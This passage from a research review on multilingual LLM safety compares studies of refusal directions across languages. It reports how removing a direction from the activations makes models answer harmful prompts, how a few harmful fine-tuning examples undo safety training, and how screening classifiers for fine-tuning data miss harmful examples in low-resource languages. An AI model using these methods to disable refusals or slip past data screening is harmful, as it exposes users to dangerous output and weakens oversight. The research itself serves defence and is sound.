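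Neither operation trains the model, so the results are easier to interpret than those of a fine-tuning attack. An attack may spread only because the model learns a new habit of complying and applies it in other languages. If a model stops refusing in Thai after researchers remove a direction computed from English prompts alone, its Thai and English refusals must already have depended on something in common.

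### Directions from English, German, Chinese and Thai

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran this test in 14 languages. They machine-translated English collections of harmful and harmless prompts into 13 other languages to make the PolyRefuse dataset. For each language, they computed directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, leaving out harmful prompts that the model was inclined to answer. They then tested the models on 572 other harmful prompts per language. They translated the answers into English where necessary and used WildGuard, a guard model, to classify whether each one complied.

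The table shows how often three of the models complied before any intervention, in six of the languages.

| Test language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Wang and colleagues call a language safety-aligned if models reliably refuse harmful prompts in it, and they single out Yoruba as misaligned. Some of the languages they call safety-aligned don't fit that definition well, since Llama-3.1-8B answered more than a quarter of the harmful Korean prompts.

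Removing the English direction raised compliance in every language, in models from the Llama-3, Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 and Yi families. Even in Yoruba, where there were fewer refusals to remove, Gemma-2-9B's compliance rose from 57% to 87%. Removing a direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts brought compliance to around 90% or higher in all the safety-aligned languages, in each of the three models in the table. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well. The Yoruba direction mostly did not, though it worked somewhat better in Gemma-2-9B, which refuses more often in Yoruba than the other two models.

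Adding the English refusal direction lowered Gemma-2-9B's compliance to 0% in most languages and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

Removing any large component from a network might disrupt refusals by damaging the network generally. To check this, Wang and colleagues measured Llama-3.1-8B's abilities in English. Removing the chosen direction cut the model's refusal rate from 99% to 2%, while its MMLU score fell from 68.5 to 68.0. Removing one of the rejected candidates left the refusal rate at 100%. Removing another cut it to 55% but lowered the model's score on a school science exam from 52.4 to 32.8. The chosen direction is therefore unusually specific to refusals, at least in that model and in English.

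Measuring compliance also overstates harm somewhat. After the intervention, Gemma-2-9B no longer refused a Korean request for a campaign to shame overweight people, but the campaign it wrote encouraged people to feel good about their bodies. Wang and colleagues report that such answers are a fairly small share of the total.

### Parallel directions, different separation

Wang and colleagues compared refusal directions across safety-aligned languages using cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for vectors at right angles. In all three models, similarity between languages was consistently high around the layers from which they took the directions. Models still refuse less reliably in some of these languages, which Wang and colleagues attribute to differences in how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie along the directions.

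The difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts can point in the same direction in two languages but be much smaller in one. Suppose a hypothetical model refuses when an activation extends more than 5 units along that direction. If harmful English prompts average 9 units and harmless ones 1, the model will rarely make a mistake. If harmful Thai prompts average 6 units and harmless ones 3, many harmful prompts will fall below 5 and the model will answer them.

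The researchers measured the separation between the two groups of prompts with the silhouette score, which compares how close each point is to its own group with how close it is to the other group. The score runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean clearer separation. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.50 for English, 0.24 for Thai, 0.23 for Chinese and 0.22 for German.

A further experiment by Wang's team supports this account. They averaged the activations of harmful prompts that a model had answered and subtracted the average for those it had refused. Adding this difference to the activations of refused prompts raised compliance from 0% to between 20% and 100%, depending on the model and language. Subtracting it from those of answered prompts lowered compliance from 100% to 25% or less. The activations of answered prompts lay between those of the harmful and harmless groups, which is consistent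 with the model only partly representing these prompts as harmful.

However, the silhouette scores predict refusals poorly. In Llama-3.1-8B, German has a lower score than Yoruba (0.22 against 0.32), yet the model complied with 3.5% of harmful prompts in German and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group that still lies too close to the harmless ones. They may be right, but then the score does not measure the separation their explanation relies on.

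### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba is the only language in PolyRefuse below class 3 on the Joshi scale, so the evidence for universality came mostly from well-supported languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian (class 3) and two class 1 languages, Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, and Tajik, a close relative of Persian, and repeated the procedure on one model, Qwen2.5-14B.

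Before any intervention, the model complied with 4.9% of the harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. With rates this high, the raw change in compliance is misleading because of a ceiling effect. Even if an intervention removes every remaining refusal in Tajik, compliance can rise by only eight points. Ivanova therefore divides the change by the room that was left:

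$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

A Δ of 1 means the intervention removed all remaining refusals, and 0 means it changed nothing. Removing the English direction raised Belarusian compliance from 0.247 to 0.998, so Δ is 0.751 / 0.753, or almost 1. Removing the Bashkir direction lowered Bashkir compliance from 0.879 to 0.722, so Δ is −0.157 / 0.121, or −1.30.

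The next table shows compliance after each removal, with Δ in brackets.

| Direction removed | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% (1.0) | 99.8% (1.0) | 97.7% (0.8) | 99.1% (0.9) |
| Belarusian | 93.2% (0.9) | 95.5% (0.9) | 89.5% (0.1) | 96.5% (0.6) |
| Bashkir | 5.9% (0.0) | 43.9% (0.3) | 72.2% (−1.3) | 84.6% (−0.9) |
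| Tajik | 33.2% (0.3) | 71.9% (0.6) | 88.6% (0.1) | 92.0% (0.0) |

Ivanova concludes that universality is "graded rather than binary". She finds that directions from English and Belarusian work in nearly all the languages, while those from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably change refusals in any. Her claim about Tajik is too strong for her own figures, in which the Tajik direction raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian (95% confidence interval 68.2% to 75.5%) and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English. So a direction from a language in which the model hardly ever refuses can still carry some of the shared signal.

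Bashkir and Tajik should also be expected to give weak directions. When a model answers nine out of ten harmful prompts in a language, it refuses so few that the difference between harmful and harmless prompts will mostly reflect other things, such as their topics. Bashkir refusals could still depend on the same mechanism as English ones, and removing the English direction did eliminate about 80% of the refusals that the model still made in Bashkir.

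The normalized effect also has a weakness, because it magnifies small changes when the model refuses few prompts before the intervention. The model initially refused only about 46 of the 572 Tajik prompts, so each prompt whose outcome changes moves Δ by about 0.02. The value of −0.9 for the Bashkir direction in Tajik comes from a drop in compliance of about seven percentage points.

Adding the English direction cut compliance from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The directions also differed more than in Wang's study. Ivanova took the English direction from layer 30, where only the Belarusian direction was close to parallel with it and the Bashkir one was almost perpendicular (cosine similarity −0.01). Bashkir's signal matched the English one best in layers 35 to 40, and Tajik's in layers 20 to 25. The model may process refusals in these languages at a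 different depth, in which case a comparison at one fixed layer will miss part of what they share.

These results come from a single model. Ivanova checked the machine translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, and was least confident about the Bashkir ones.

### Literal and localized prompts in four African languages

A machine-translated prompt may sound foreign to speakers of the language, and a model that refuses it might not refuse the same request in local phrasing. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each harmful prompt in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The first was a literal translation corrected by native speakers, and the second was reworded to fit local language and culture. They measured activations in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

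For each language ℓ they computed the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, $\mathbf{r}_\ell$, and asked how much of the English direction it contains:

$$\text{retained component} = \frac{\mathbf{r}_{\text{en}}^{\top}\,\mathbf{r}_{\ell}}{\mathbf{r}_{\text{en}}^{\top}\,\mathbf{r}_{\text{en}}} \times 100$$

The result is 100% if the two vectors are identical, 50% if the second points the same way but is half as long, and 0% if they are at right angles. It is negative if harmful prompts in the other language move activations away from the English refusal direction. The table gives the values at layer 16, first for literal prompts and then for localized ones.

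| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 27.3%, 27.7% | −7.4%, −7.7% | −1.1%, −2.3% |
| Twi | 5.8%, 4.9% | 3.7%, 2.4% | 8.6%, 6.6% |
| Hausa | −1.6%, −3.7% | −0.6%, −2.9% | 1.0%, −2.2% |
| Amharic | −7.4%, −7.6% | 2.1%, 1.9% | −1.2%, 0.5% |

All the values are below 10% except for Swahili in Llama. Native speakers who read the models' answers also found that Llama refused comparatively well in Swahili. Local phrasing made little difference by this measure. The vectors for literal and localized prompts in the same language had cosine similarities between 0.95 and 0.996, so the vectors differed far more between English and the African languages than between the two kinds of prompt.

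Oppong and colleagues take this as strong evidence against a universal representation of harm in these languages. But their harmless prompts came from different collections in each language, such as a corpus of parallel translations for Twi and a dataset of instructions for Amharic. Each language's vector therefore includes differences between these sources, which could lower the retained component even if the model represented harm identically in every language. Wang and Ivanova avoided this problem by translating the same harmless prompts into every language.

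The researchers also did not remove or add any direction, and they describe their evidence as correlational. In Ivanova's experiment, the Bashkir and English directions were nearly at right angles at the layer she used, yet removing the English direction eliminated most of the remaining Bashkir refusals. Hausa or Twi refusals, where they occur, could therefore still depend on the English direction even when the retained component is low.

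Poor comprehension is another possible cause. Oppong and colleagues argue that models often understand a harmful prompt but fail to connect it to their refusal mechanism, citing a coherent Swahili answer in which Mistral complied with a harmful request. However, the native speaker who commented on that example noted that the model failed to understand one version of the prompt and only partly understood the other. The models also split Amharic script into many small fragments, which probably distorts the activations.

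*LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, proposes that a model's representation of refusal is tied to high-resource languages. It estimates that 55% of English refusal behaviour disappears in Igala, a language of Nigeria. This estimate comes entirely from refusal rates, so it shows that models refuse less in Igala but not where in the activations the difference arises.

### Writing a direction into the weights

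Researchers can also make the change permanent. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, computed a direction $\hat{\mathbf{s}}$ from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and added it to every weight matrix *W* whose output goes into the running list of numbers for each token:

$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat{\mathbf{s}}\,\bar{\mathbf{w}}^{\top}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{w}}$ is the average of the matrix's rows. For a typical input, the new term pushes the output a little further in the direction of refusal.

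To test transfer, they computed refusal directions from English and from machine-translated Arabic prompts, then tested each edited model on harmful prompts in both languages. The table shows the share of prompts the models refused.

| Model | Test language | Original | English direction added | Arabic direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 79.5% | 92.7% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Arabic | 71.8% | 86.7% | 84.7% |
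| Qwen2.5-7B | English | 95.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Arabic | 98.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Yi-6B | English | 81.3% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| Yi-6B | Arabic | 34.6% | 77.8% | 50.9% |

The Arabic and English directions each increased refusals in both languages. Qwen2.5-7B had almost no room to improve, so Yi-6B's result is the most informative. Yi-6B refused poorly in Arabic, and the Arabic direction raised its Arabic refusals by 16 points, while the English direction raised them by 43. The Arabic direction brought English refusals to 100%. Similarly, the Tajik direction in Ivanova's study had more effect in English and Belarusian than in Tajik.

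The cross-lingual test covers only harmful prompts. In a separate check on ordinary English instructions, Yi-6B's compliance fell only from 99.6% to 97.7%, but the researchers report no such check in Arabic. Some of the gain in Arabic might come from the model refusing more prompts of every kind.

### One direction or several

Later English-language studies have found a more complicated structure than a single refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The directions differed, but adding any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful prompts and also more harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, describes related work from 2025 that found families of directions, each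 able to control refusals.

Removing the English direction may therefore disable only one of several mechanisms that could produce refusals in a given language. The high compliance rates after removal suggest that in well-supported languages the other mechanisms do not make up for the loss.

A model must also recognise a request as harmful before it can refuse for that reason. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal at the tokens that follow it. According to *Minionese*, models can still represent a prompt as harmful even when a jailbreak suppresses the refusal. Wang's team therefore describe their analysis as "downstream" of the point where the model identifies harm.

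In languages with weak safety, the earlier step may matter more. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied harmful prompts in Indian languages that a multilingual model had answered. Adding the harmfulness direction at layer 10 made the model refuse 65% of them, but only 4% of harmless prompts. A random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful prompts. In a comparison of layers, the effect peaked at 93% in layer 8 and fell to 29% by layer 14. The refusal direction from the position where the model begins its answer did not reliably restore refusals, even though it correlated well with them. Unlike Wang's results, this suggests that some refusal directions mainly reflect a decision already made in earlier layers.

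### Whether a fine-tuning attack erases the direction

A shared direction would help explain why fine-tuning attacks transfer. If refusals in English, Italian and Arabic all depend on it, an attack that disables it through English examples would weaken refusals in all three. Removing a direction by hand shows that an attack could work this way, but not that fine-tuning attacks do. Fine-tuning can make the harmful training answers more likely in several ways. Harmful prompts might no longer activate the direction, or it might no longer affect later layers. The attack might also leave refusals largely alone and strengthen the model's tendency to produce harmful answers, which Orgad and colleagues traced to weights largely separate from those behind refusal. Any of these changes could carry over to other languages.

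Comparing the refusal direction before and after an attack helps to separate these possibilities. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* did this for harmful fine-tuning, though not across languages. The researchers took harmful instructions that a model had begun to answer after the attack and computed how their activations differed from those of harmless instructions. Adding this difference to the activations for other harmless instructions still led to high refusal rates, so the attack had evidently not erased the refusal direction. The effect was slightly weaker when the attack had used more examples.

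Abu Shairah and colleagues found something similar in the Dolphin models, which their developers fine-tuned to ignore safety. A system prompt telling the models to refuse harmful requests restored enough of the refusal signal for the researchers to compute a refusal direction. Writing this direction into the weights and removing the system prompt raised the refusal rate of a Dolphin version of Qwen2.5-3B from 50% to 86%, and that of a Dolphin version of Llama-3.1-8B from 66% to 100%. When the researchers computed the direction without the system prompt, writing it into the weights made three of the four Dolphin models they tested refuse less often than before.

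Writing the refusal direction into the weights worked less well after harmless fine-tuning. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on everyday instructions lowered its refusal rate from 99.8% to 82.7%, and writing in the direction afterwards raised it only to 85.5%. When Abu Shairah and colleagues wrote in the direction before fine-tuning, the rate stayed at 98.6%. They suggest that a change along a single direction cannot fully repair the representations that training has disrupted. In Hawkins and colleagues' multilingual experiment, which also used harmless data, the relationship between how far a model's safety direction moved and how much its refusals declined differed between model families.

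A direct test of the multilingual question would compute the refusal direction in several languages, fine-tune the model on harmful examples in one of them, and compute the directions again. Adding the original English direction back to the attacked model would help show what the attack had done. If this restored refusals in every language, the attack would mainly have stopped harmful prompts from activating a direction that the model could still use. If it restored them in English but not in Arabic, the attack would have removed refusals differently in the two languages.

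## Experiments that add safety in one language

Fine-tuning on harmful examples in one language weakened refusals in every language that Poppi and colleagues tested, and Wang and colleagues found much the same effect when they removed an English refusal direction. But in the first experiments that added safety training in English, the training mostly failed to protect other languages, as it should have if all languages draw on the same safety mechanism. A theory that languages share a safety mechanism has to explain both results.

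### Safety training that stayed in English

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues gave safety training to the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had received none. They used HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences between pairs of answers, machine-translated from English into four high-resource languages (Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Urdu, Halh Mongolian and Kamba, a language of Kenya). They trained the model with either supervised fine-tuning, which trains directly on good answers, or reinforcement learning from human feedback.

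They then sent harmful prompts to each copy, translated the answers into English and had GPT-4 label them harmful, harmless or irrelevant. Their harmful rate leaves out the irrelevant answers:

$$\text{harmful rate} = \frac{\text{harmful}}{\text{harmful} + \text{harmless}}$$

The table gives harmful rates, averaged over languages in the last two columns.

| Training | English | Four other high-resource languages | Five low-resource languages |
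|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 75% | 80% |
| Fine-tuning in all ten languages | 52% | 59% | 71% |
| Reinforcement learning in all ten | 63% | 67% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning in English only | 43% | 71% | 82% |
| Fine-tuning in Kamba only | 79% | 74% | 81% |

Safety fine-tuning in English halved the rate of harmful responses in English, lowered it by four percentage points in the other high-resource languages and had no effect in the low-resource ones. Safety fine-tuning in Kamba did not help even in Kamba, where the rate went from 74% to 75%.

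Shen and colleagues trace the failure to pretraining. The harmful rate was almost the same in both groups of languages until safety training. The reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, picked the preferred answer 63% of the time in high-resource languages but 49% in low-resource ones, no better than guessing. This is apparently because the model had seen too little text in languages such as Kamba to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

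They also tried the training on ALMA, a version of Llama-2 with extra pretraining on multilingual text. The harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than Llama-2's in both the low-resource and the high-resource languages, which is weak support for the idea that more pretraining text would close the gap between them.

The harmful rates here are unreliable because each is based on a small share of the answers. The base model gave a relevant answer to only 26% of the English prompts and about 25% of those in low-resource languages. Noise may explain changes of a few points in other languages, but it is unlikely to explain the large improvement in English.

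### Why toxicity training carried over

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, found that a different kind of safety training did spread from English to other languages. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely than the other. They trained on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation.

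Researchers tested six models in 17 languages by giving them the start of a text and sampling 25 short continuations. For mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion weights, an automatic scorer found at least one toxic continuation for 46.8% of prompts before safety training in one language and for 3.9% afterwards. For Llama-3-8B, the share fell from 64.2% to 20.1%.

Continuing a hostile sentence without insults is easier than refusing a harmful request, because the model can do it just by choosing milder words. A request for help with fraud may contain no offensive words, so the model has to understand the request's purpose and then decline.

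The researchers also looked for the cause inside mGPT and found 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that promoted toxic words in several languages at once. Turning these neurons down by hand reduced the average toxicity score over the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032, and English training made them respond less in all the languages. The training therefore suppressed a component the languages already shared. In that respect it is more like an attack that disables refusals than like teaching a model to refuse.

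Transfer was weaker in languages that the model represented less similarly to English. Li, Yong and Bach measured this similarity by how often a sentence's internal representation matched that of its English translation. This match rate correlated with the reduction in toxicity (r = 0.73), and toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. The study included no low-resource languages because its toxicity scorer did not support any.

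### Restoring refusals in twelve European languages

Newer experiments can use better multilingual models. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) started from versions of Llama-3.1 whose refusal direction other developers had removed. They generated harmful prompts in 12 European languages, paired each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and trained the models with DPO to prefer the refusal. Each language had 2,889 training prompts and 1,400 separate test prompts.

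Safety training in English alone cut the average violation rate across the 12 languages from 59.4% to 2.5% in the model with 8 billion weights, and from 67.9% to 5.1% in the one with 70 billion. The smaller model's highest rate after training was 6.2%, in Latvian. The larger model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the Slovenian prompts and 13.5% of the Slovak ones.

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English training is insufficient to ensure safety in other languages. The Slovenian result supports this conclusion, because training on all 12 languages lowered the Slovenian rate to 1.5%. But the multilingual run used 12 times as much data, and in the smaller model English training alone did slightly better on average than the multilingual run (2.5% against 3.5%).

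They also trained the smaller model on one language at a time. The table gives a selection of the violation rates.

| Training language | English prompts | French prompts | Polish prompts | Latvian prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 49.7% | 79.0% | 53.9% |
| English | 0.9% | 4.3% | 2.0% | 6.2% |
| French | 1.1% | 1.1% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Polish | 12.0% | 6.3% | 3.4% | 19.6% |
| Latvian | 35.0% | 12.3% | 33.0% | 8.1% |

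Safety spread from every training language, but it spread much better from English and French than from Latvian.

Two features of the design probably make these results look better than they should. The same procedure produced the training and test prompts, so the two sets were similar. All the training prompts were harmful, which could teach a model to refuse too readily. English training also made the smaller model much less likely to answer German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian questions in the same language. Some of the safety gains in other languages may therefore be refusals written in English, which still prevent harm but serve the user poorly.

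### Training the pathways that languages share

Miao and colleagues found pathways of neurons that English shares with other languages when a model refuses. For training, they translated harmful English prompts and their refusals into the other languages and used the English and translated versions together. They updated only the weights in the English safety pathways, which made up between 0.46% and 0.71% of each model.

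The violation rates fell sharply in Bengali and Swahili, two of the weaker languages.

| Model and test set | Bengali, before | Bengali, after | Swahili, before | Swahili, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-x | 40.1% | 2.1% | 48.6% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 49.5% | 10.8% | 37.8% | 5.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, AdvBench-x | 6.7% | 0.6% | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, MultiJail | 20.3% | 4.1% | 14.6% | 2.9% |

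The choice of which weights to update mattered more for Qwen3-8B than for Llama-3.1-8B. On MultiJail, updating the safety pathways lowered Qwen3-8B's average rate from 28.1% to 8.3%, while updating an equal number of random pathways lowered it only to 26.9%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the safety pathways lowered the rate from 31.9% to 5.0% and random pathways lowered it to 9.0%, so most of the gain there came from the training data.

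The training data included Bengali and Swahili, so these results do not show that safety spreads from English. Two other tests address this question. In one, the researchers left a single language out of Gemma's training and then tested the model in that language. Across five languages left out in this way, the average MultiJail rate still fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. The rate remained highest in Bengali, where it fell from 13.0% to 7.3%. However, the main comparison lists a Bengali rate of 20.3% for the untouched model on the same test.

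When they trained on English data alone, the results again varied by model. Gemma's MultiJail rate fell from 12.3% to 3.9%, close to the 2.3% it reached with translations. Qwen3-8B ended at 23.4% with English data and 8.3% with translations. Qwen3's starting rates for the two test sets appear to be swapped in the paper, so its MultiJail rate before training was either 15.2% or 22.8%. English training did not lower the rate in either case.

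Miao and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the difference. Let $L_X$ be the loss on safe answers in language *X*, which is low when the model readily gives them. A small training step on English data and some data in *X* changes this loss by about

$$\Delta L_X \approx -\eta\left(\nabla L_X \cdot \nabla L_{\text{en}} + \alpha\,\lVert \nabla L_X \rVert^2\right)$$

Here η is the size of the step, α is the weight given to examples in *X*, and the gradients cover only the weights in both languages' safety pathways. With English data alone, α is zero and only the first term remains, so training protects *X* only to the extent that the same weight changes improve safety in both languages. The second term is never negative, so examples in *X* always help.

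The researchers checked this by comparing how the shared neurons respond to harmful prompts in English and in other languages. The responses agreed in all the languages, but usually less in those with little pretraining text, such as Nepali. The formula helps explain why safety training in English transfers to some languages better than others. It does not explain why removing safety spreads more easily than adding it, because the same agreement between gradients would make a small step away from safety transfer as well as a small step towards it.

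### Recognizing harm and triggering a refusal

The main candidate explanation divides a refusal into two steps. The model first recognizes, in the language of the prompt, that a request is harmful, and this recognition then triggers a refusal mechanism that all the languages share. An attack that disables the shared mechanism would remove refusals in every language. Training the model to recognize harm in English would help another language only if the recognition carries over.

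Suppose a model recognizes 90% of harmful requests in English and 40% in Swahili, and refuses 95% of the requests it recognizes. It then refuses 86% of the English requests (0.90 × 0.95) and 38% of the Swahili ones. If an attack makes the model refuse only 10% of the requests it recognizes, the refusal rates fall to 9% in English and 4% in Swahili. If English training instead raises the original model's recognition in English to 99%, its English refusal rate rises to 94%, while its Swahili rate stays at 38%.

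In Ivanova's experiment, removing the English refusal direction eliminated most of the few refusals that remained in Bashkir and Tajik, as expected if the second step is common to all languages. This account could also explain why the two main training studies got different results. Llama-2 had no refusal training and little training text in Hausa or Kamba, so it needed to learn both steps. The Llama-3.1 models had lost their refusal direction but probably not their ability to recognize harm, so English training may only have had to restore the refusal trigger.

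The claim that recognition fails in low-resource languages is the weak point. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested this claim in Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. On average, these models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba.

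The researchers computed a harmfulness direction from the high-resource languages and scored each prompt by how far its activation extended along that direction. They then measured how often a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one, where random scores would give 0.5. The result was above 0.85 for most combinations of model and language, including some in which the model rarely refused. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages still scored lower than those in high-resource languages. Adding the direction to the activations brought back many refusals, but it had to be added at greater strength for the low-resource languages.

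This suggests a modified version of the two-step account, in which a model often recognizes harm in Swahili but too weakly to trigger a refusal. English training could leave that weak signal unchanged, while an attack on the trigger would still stop refusals in both languages. But the test may have been too easy. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) reports that the representation of harm gets worse in lower-resource languages when the harmless prompts are hard to distinguish from harmful ones.

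Aziz and colleagues also built a classifier from the high-resource data and added the direction only to prompts it classified as harmful. This raised Qwen's refusals of harmful Swahili prompts from 22.9% to 56.6%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.0% to 10.6%. In Llama, the method made refusals less selective until the researchers supplied 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each target language.

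The failures that remained after this calibration differed by model. In Gemma, 94% were harmful prompts that the classifier had missed, which suggests that the problem was recognizing harm. In Qwen, 68% were prompts that the model answered even though the classifier had flagged them and the researchers had added the direction, so a weak signal cannot fully explain those failures.

### Rival explanations

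The Latvian results are harder to reconcile with a common trigger. If Latvian training had restored that trigger, English should have gained at least as much safety as Latvian, since the model recognizes harm best in English. But English kept a larger share of its original violation rate than any of the other 11 languages. This fits a rival account in which there is no language-neutral mechanism and English is just the language in which the model is best trained to refuse. Safety would then spread well from English to languages the model handles similarly, and less well in the other direction. That account does not easily explain Poppi and colleagues' results, in which harmful training in Bengali and Tagalog also removed refusals in English.

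Another possibility is that answering is a model's default. Before any safety training, Llama-2 gave harmful responses at about the same rate in high- and low-resource languages. Safety training then teaches the model to refuse, more successfully in some languages than in others, and an attack returns the model to its original behavior in all of them. This would make removing safety easier than adding it, even if languages share no refusal mechanism.

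The asymmetry may also be smaller than it looks, because the experiments used different models and languages. Poppi and colleagues attacked 2024 models in fairly well-supported languages, while Shen and colleagues tried to add safety to a 2023 model in languages it could barely use. When Krasnodębska and colleagues trained a 2024 model in European languages, safety training in English spread about as widely as harmful training does. Nobody appears to have added and removed safety in the same model with the same languages and number of examples, so the size of any real asymmetry is unknown.

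## Tests of data screening in languages other than English

A company that hosts fine-tuning can run a classifier over the examples a customer uploads, test the tuned model before release, and filter the model's answers once it is in use. Microsoft doesn't charge for an Azure training job that fails its screen, and it tells the customer which types of harm it found. OpenAI tells customers which categories of harm a tuned model failed. Filtering can depend on the customer. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation model to protect their users, but someone who has deliberately removed a model's refusals has no reason to use it.

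Data screening protects only hosted services, because these checks don't apply to an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it. It also depends on a classifier that works in the language of the data. Poppi and colleagues removed English refusals by fine-tuning on Bengali and Tagalog examples, so a classifier that works poorly in Bengali puts English speakers at risk too.

### What a missed example costs

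A classifier's recall is the share of harmful items it flags. If a customer uploads 1,000 harmful examples and the provider deletes the ones its classifier flags, 50 remain in the training data at 95% recall and 400 remain at 60% recall. The latter is four times the 100 that Poppi and colleagues used in each attack.

Even the 50 harmful examples that a classifier with 95% recall would miss could weaken a model's safety training, since Qi and colleagues needed only ten examples to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. The comparison is rough, because the missed examples may be milder than the ones the classifier catches.

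A provider can also reject the whole file, as Microsoft does. If a classifier with recall *r* judges *n* harmful examples independently, the chance that it flags none of them is

$$P(\text{none flagged}) = (1 - r)^n$$

If a classifier has a recall of only 5% and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses every example in a file of 100 harmful ones is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But its errors are unlikely to be independent. If it hardly understands Bengali, it may miss every Bengali example for the same reason. In 2023, OpenAI's screening flagged none of Qi and colleagues' 100 harmful examples, even though they were in English.

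False alarms limit how strictly a provider can screen data. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless examples will flag about ten in a harmless file of 1,000 examples. If the provider rejected every file with a flag, almost no large file would pass. The provider has to tolerate some flags or count only severe ones, and either choice lets more harmful data through.

### What OpenAI publishes about languages

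OpenAI replaced its moderation model in September 2024 with one built on GPT-4o. According to *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), the new model did better than the old one in 98% of 40 languages on an internal test. Its scores in nine languages other than English, including Spanish, Chinese and Vietnamese, were higher than the old model's score in English.

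The largest gains were in Telugu (6.4 times), Bengali (5.6 times) and Marathi (4.6 times). OpenAI measured them with AUPRC, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a classifier finds most of the harmful text with few false alarms. Since the new score cannot exceed 1, the old model scored at most 0.16 in Telugu and 0.18 in Bengali, which is poor. The new model's score could still be modest even after a large gain, so the gains alone do not establish that it is good at Telugu.

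In June 2026, OpenAI published an information sheet on the same model, *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). It reports tests from the model's release in 2024, with a score for each of 13 categories of harm but none for individual languages. The scores range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. The category closest to the harmful instructions in an attack dataset is "illicit", which covers advice on how to commit wrongdoing. The model scores 0.747 on it, but this does not show how well the model recognises such advice in Bengali.

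It is also unclear how far these figures apply to fine-tuning. Nine of the 13 categories in which OpenAI tests a tuned model share names with categories in the moderation model, which suggests the tests and the moderation model are related. But OpenAI's fine-tuning guide does not name the classifier or the languages of the test prompts. These checks will matter less as the service closes. Since 2 July 2026, OpenAI has accepted new training jobs only from organisations that had used a tuned model in the previous 60 days.

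OpenAI has also released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight guard model that judges text against a policy written by the user. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives the model's results in 14 languages on a translated version of the MMLU exam. OpenAI notes that these results do not directly measure how well the model classifies content.

### Guard models in ten African languages

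*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026), an independent benchmark, gives a more direct measurement. It tested eight guard models and seven general models on conversations between a user and an AI assistant. The conversations were based on difficult questions from experts in six African countries, including doctors, teachers and lawyers. GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how an assistant should handle each question. Two other models then wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them.

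The researchers translated the rules and conversations into African languages with Google Translate and kept only the pairs that scored above 70% for translation quality. This left 2,307 test items in ten languages.

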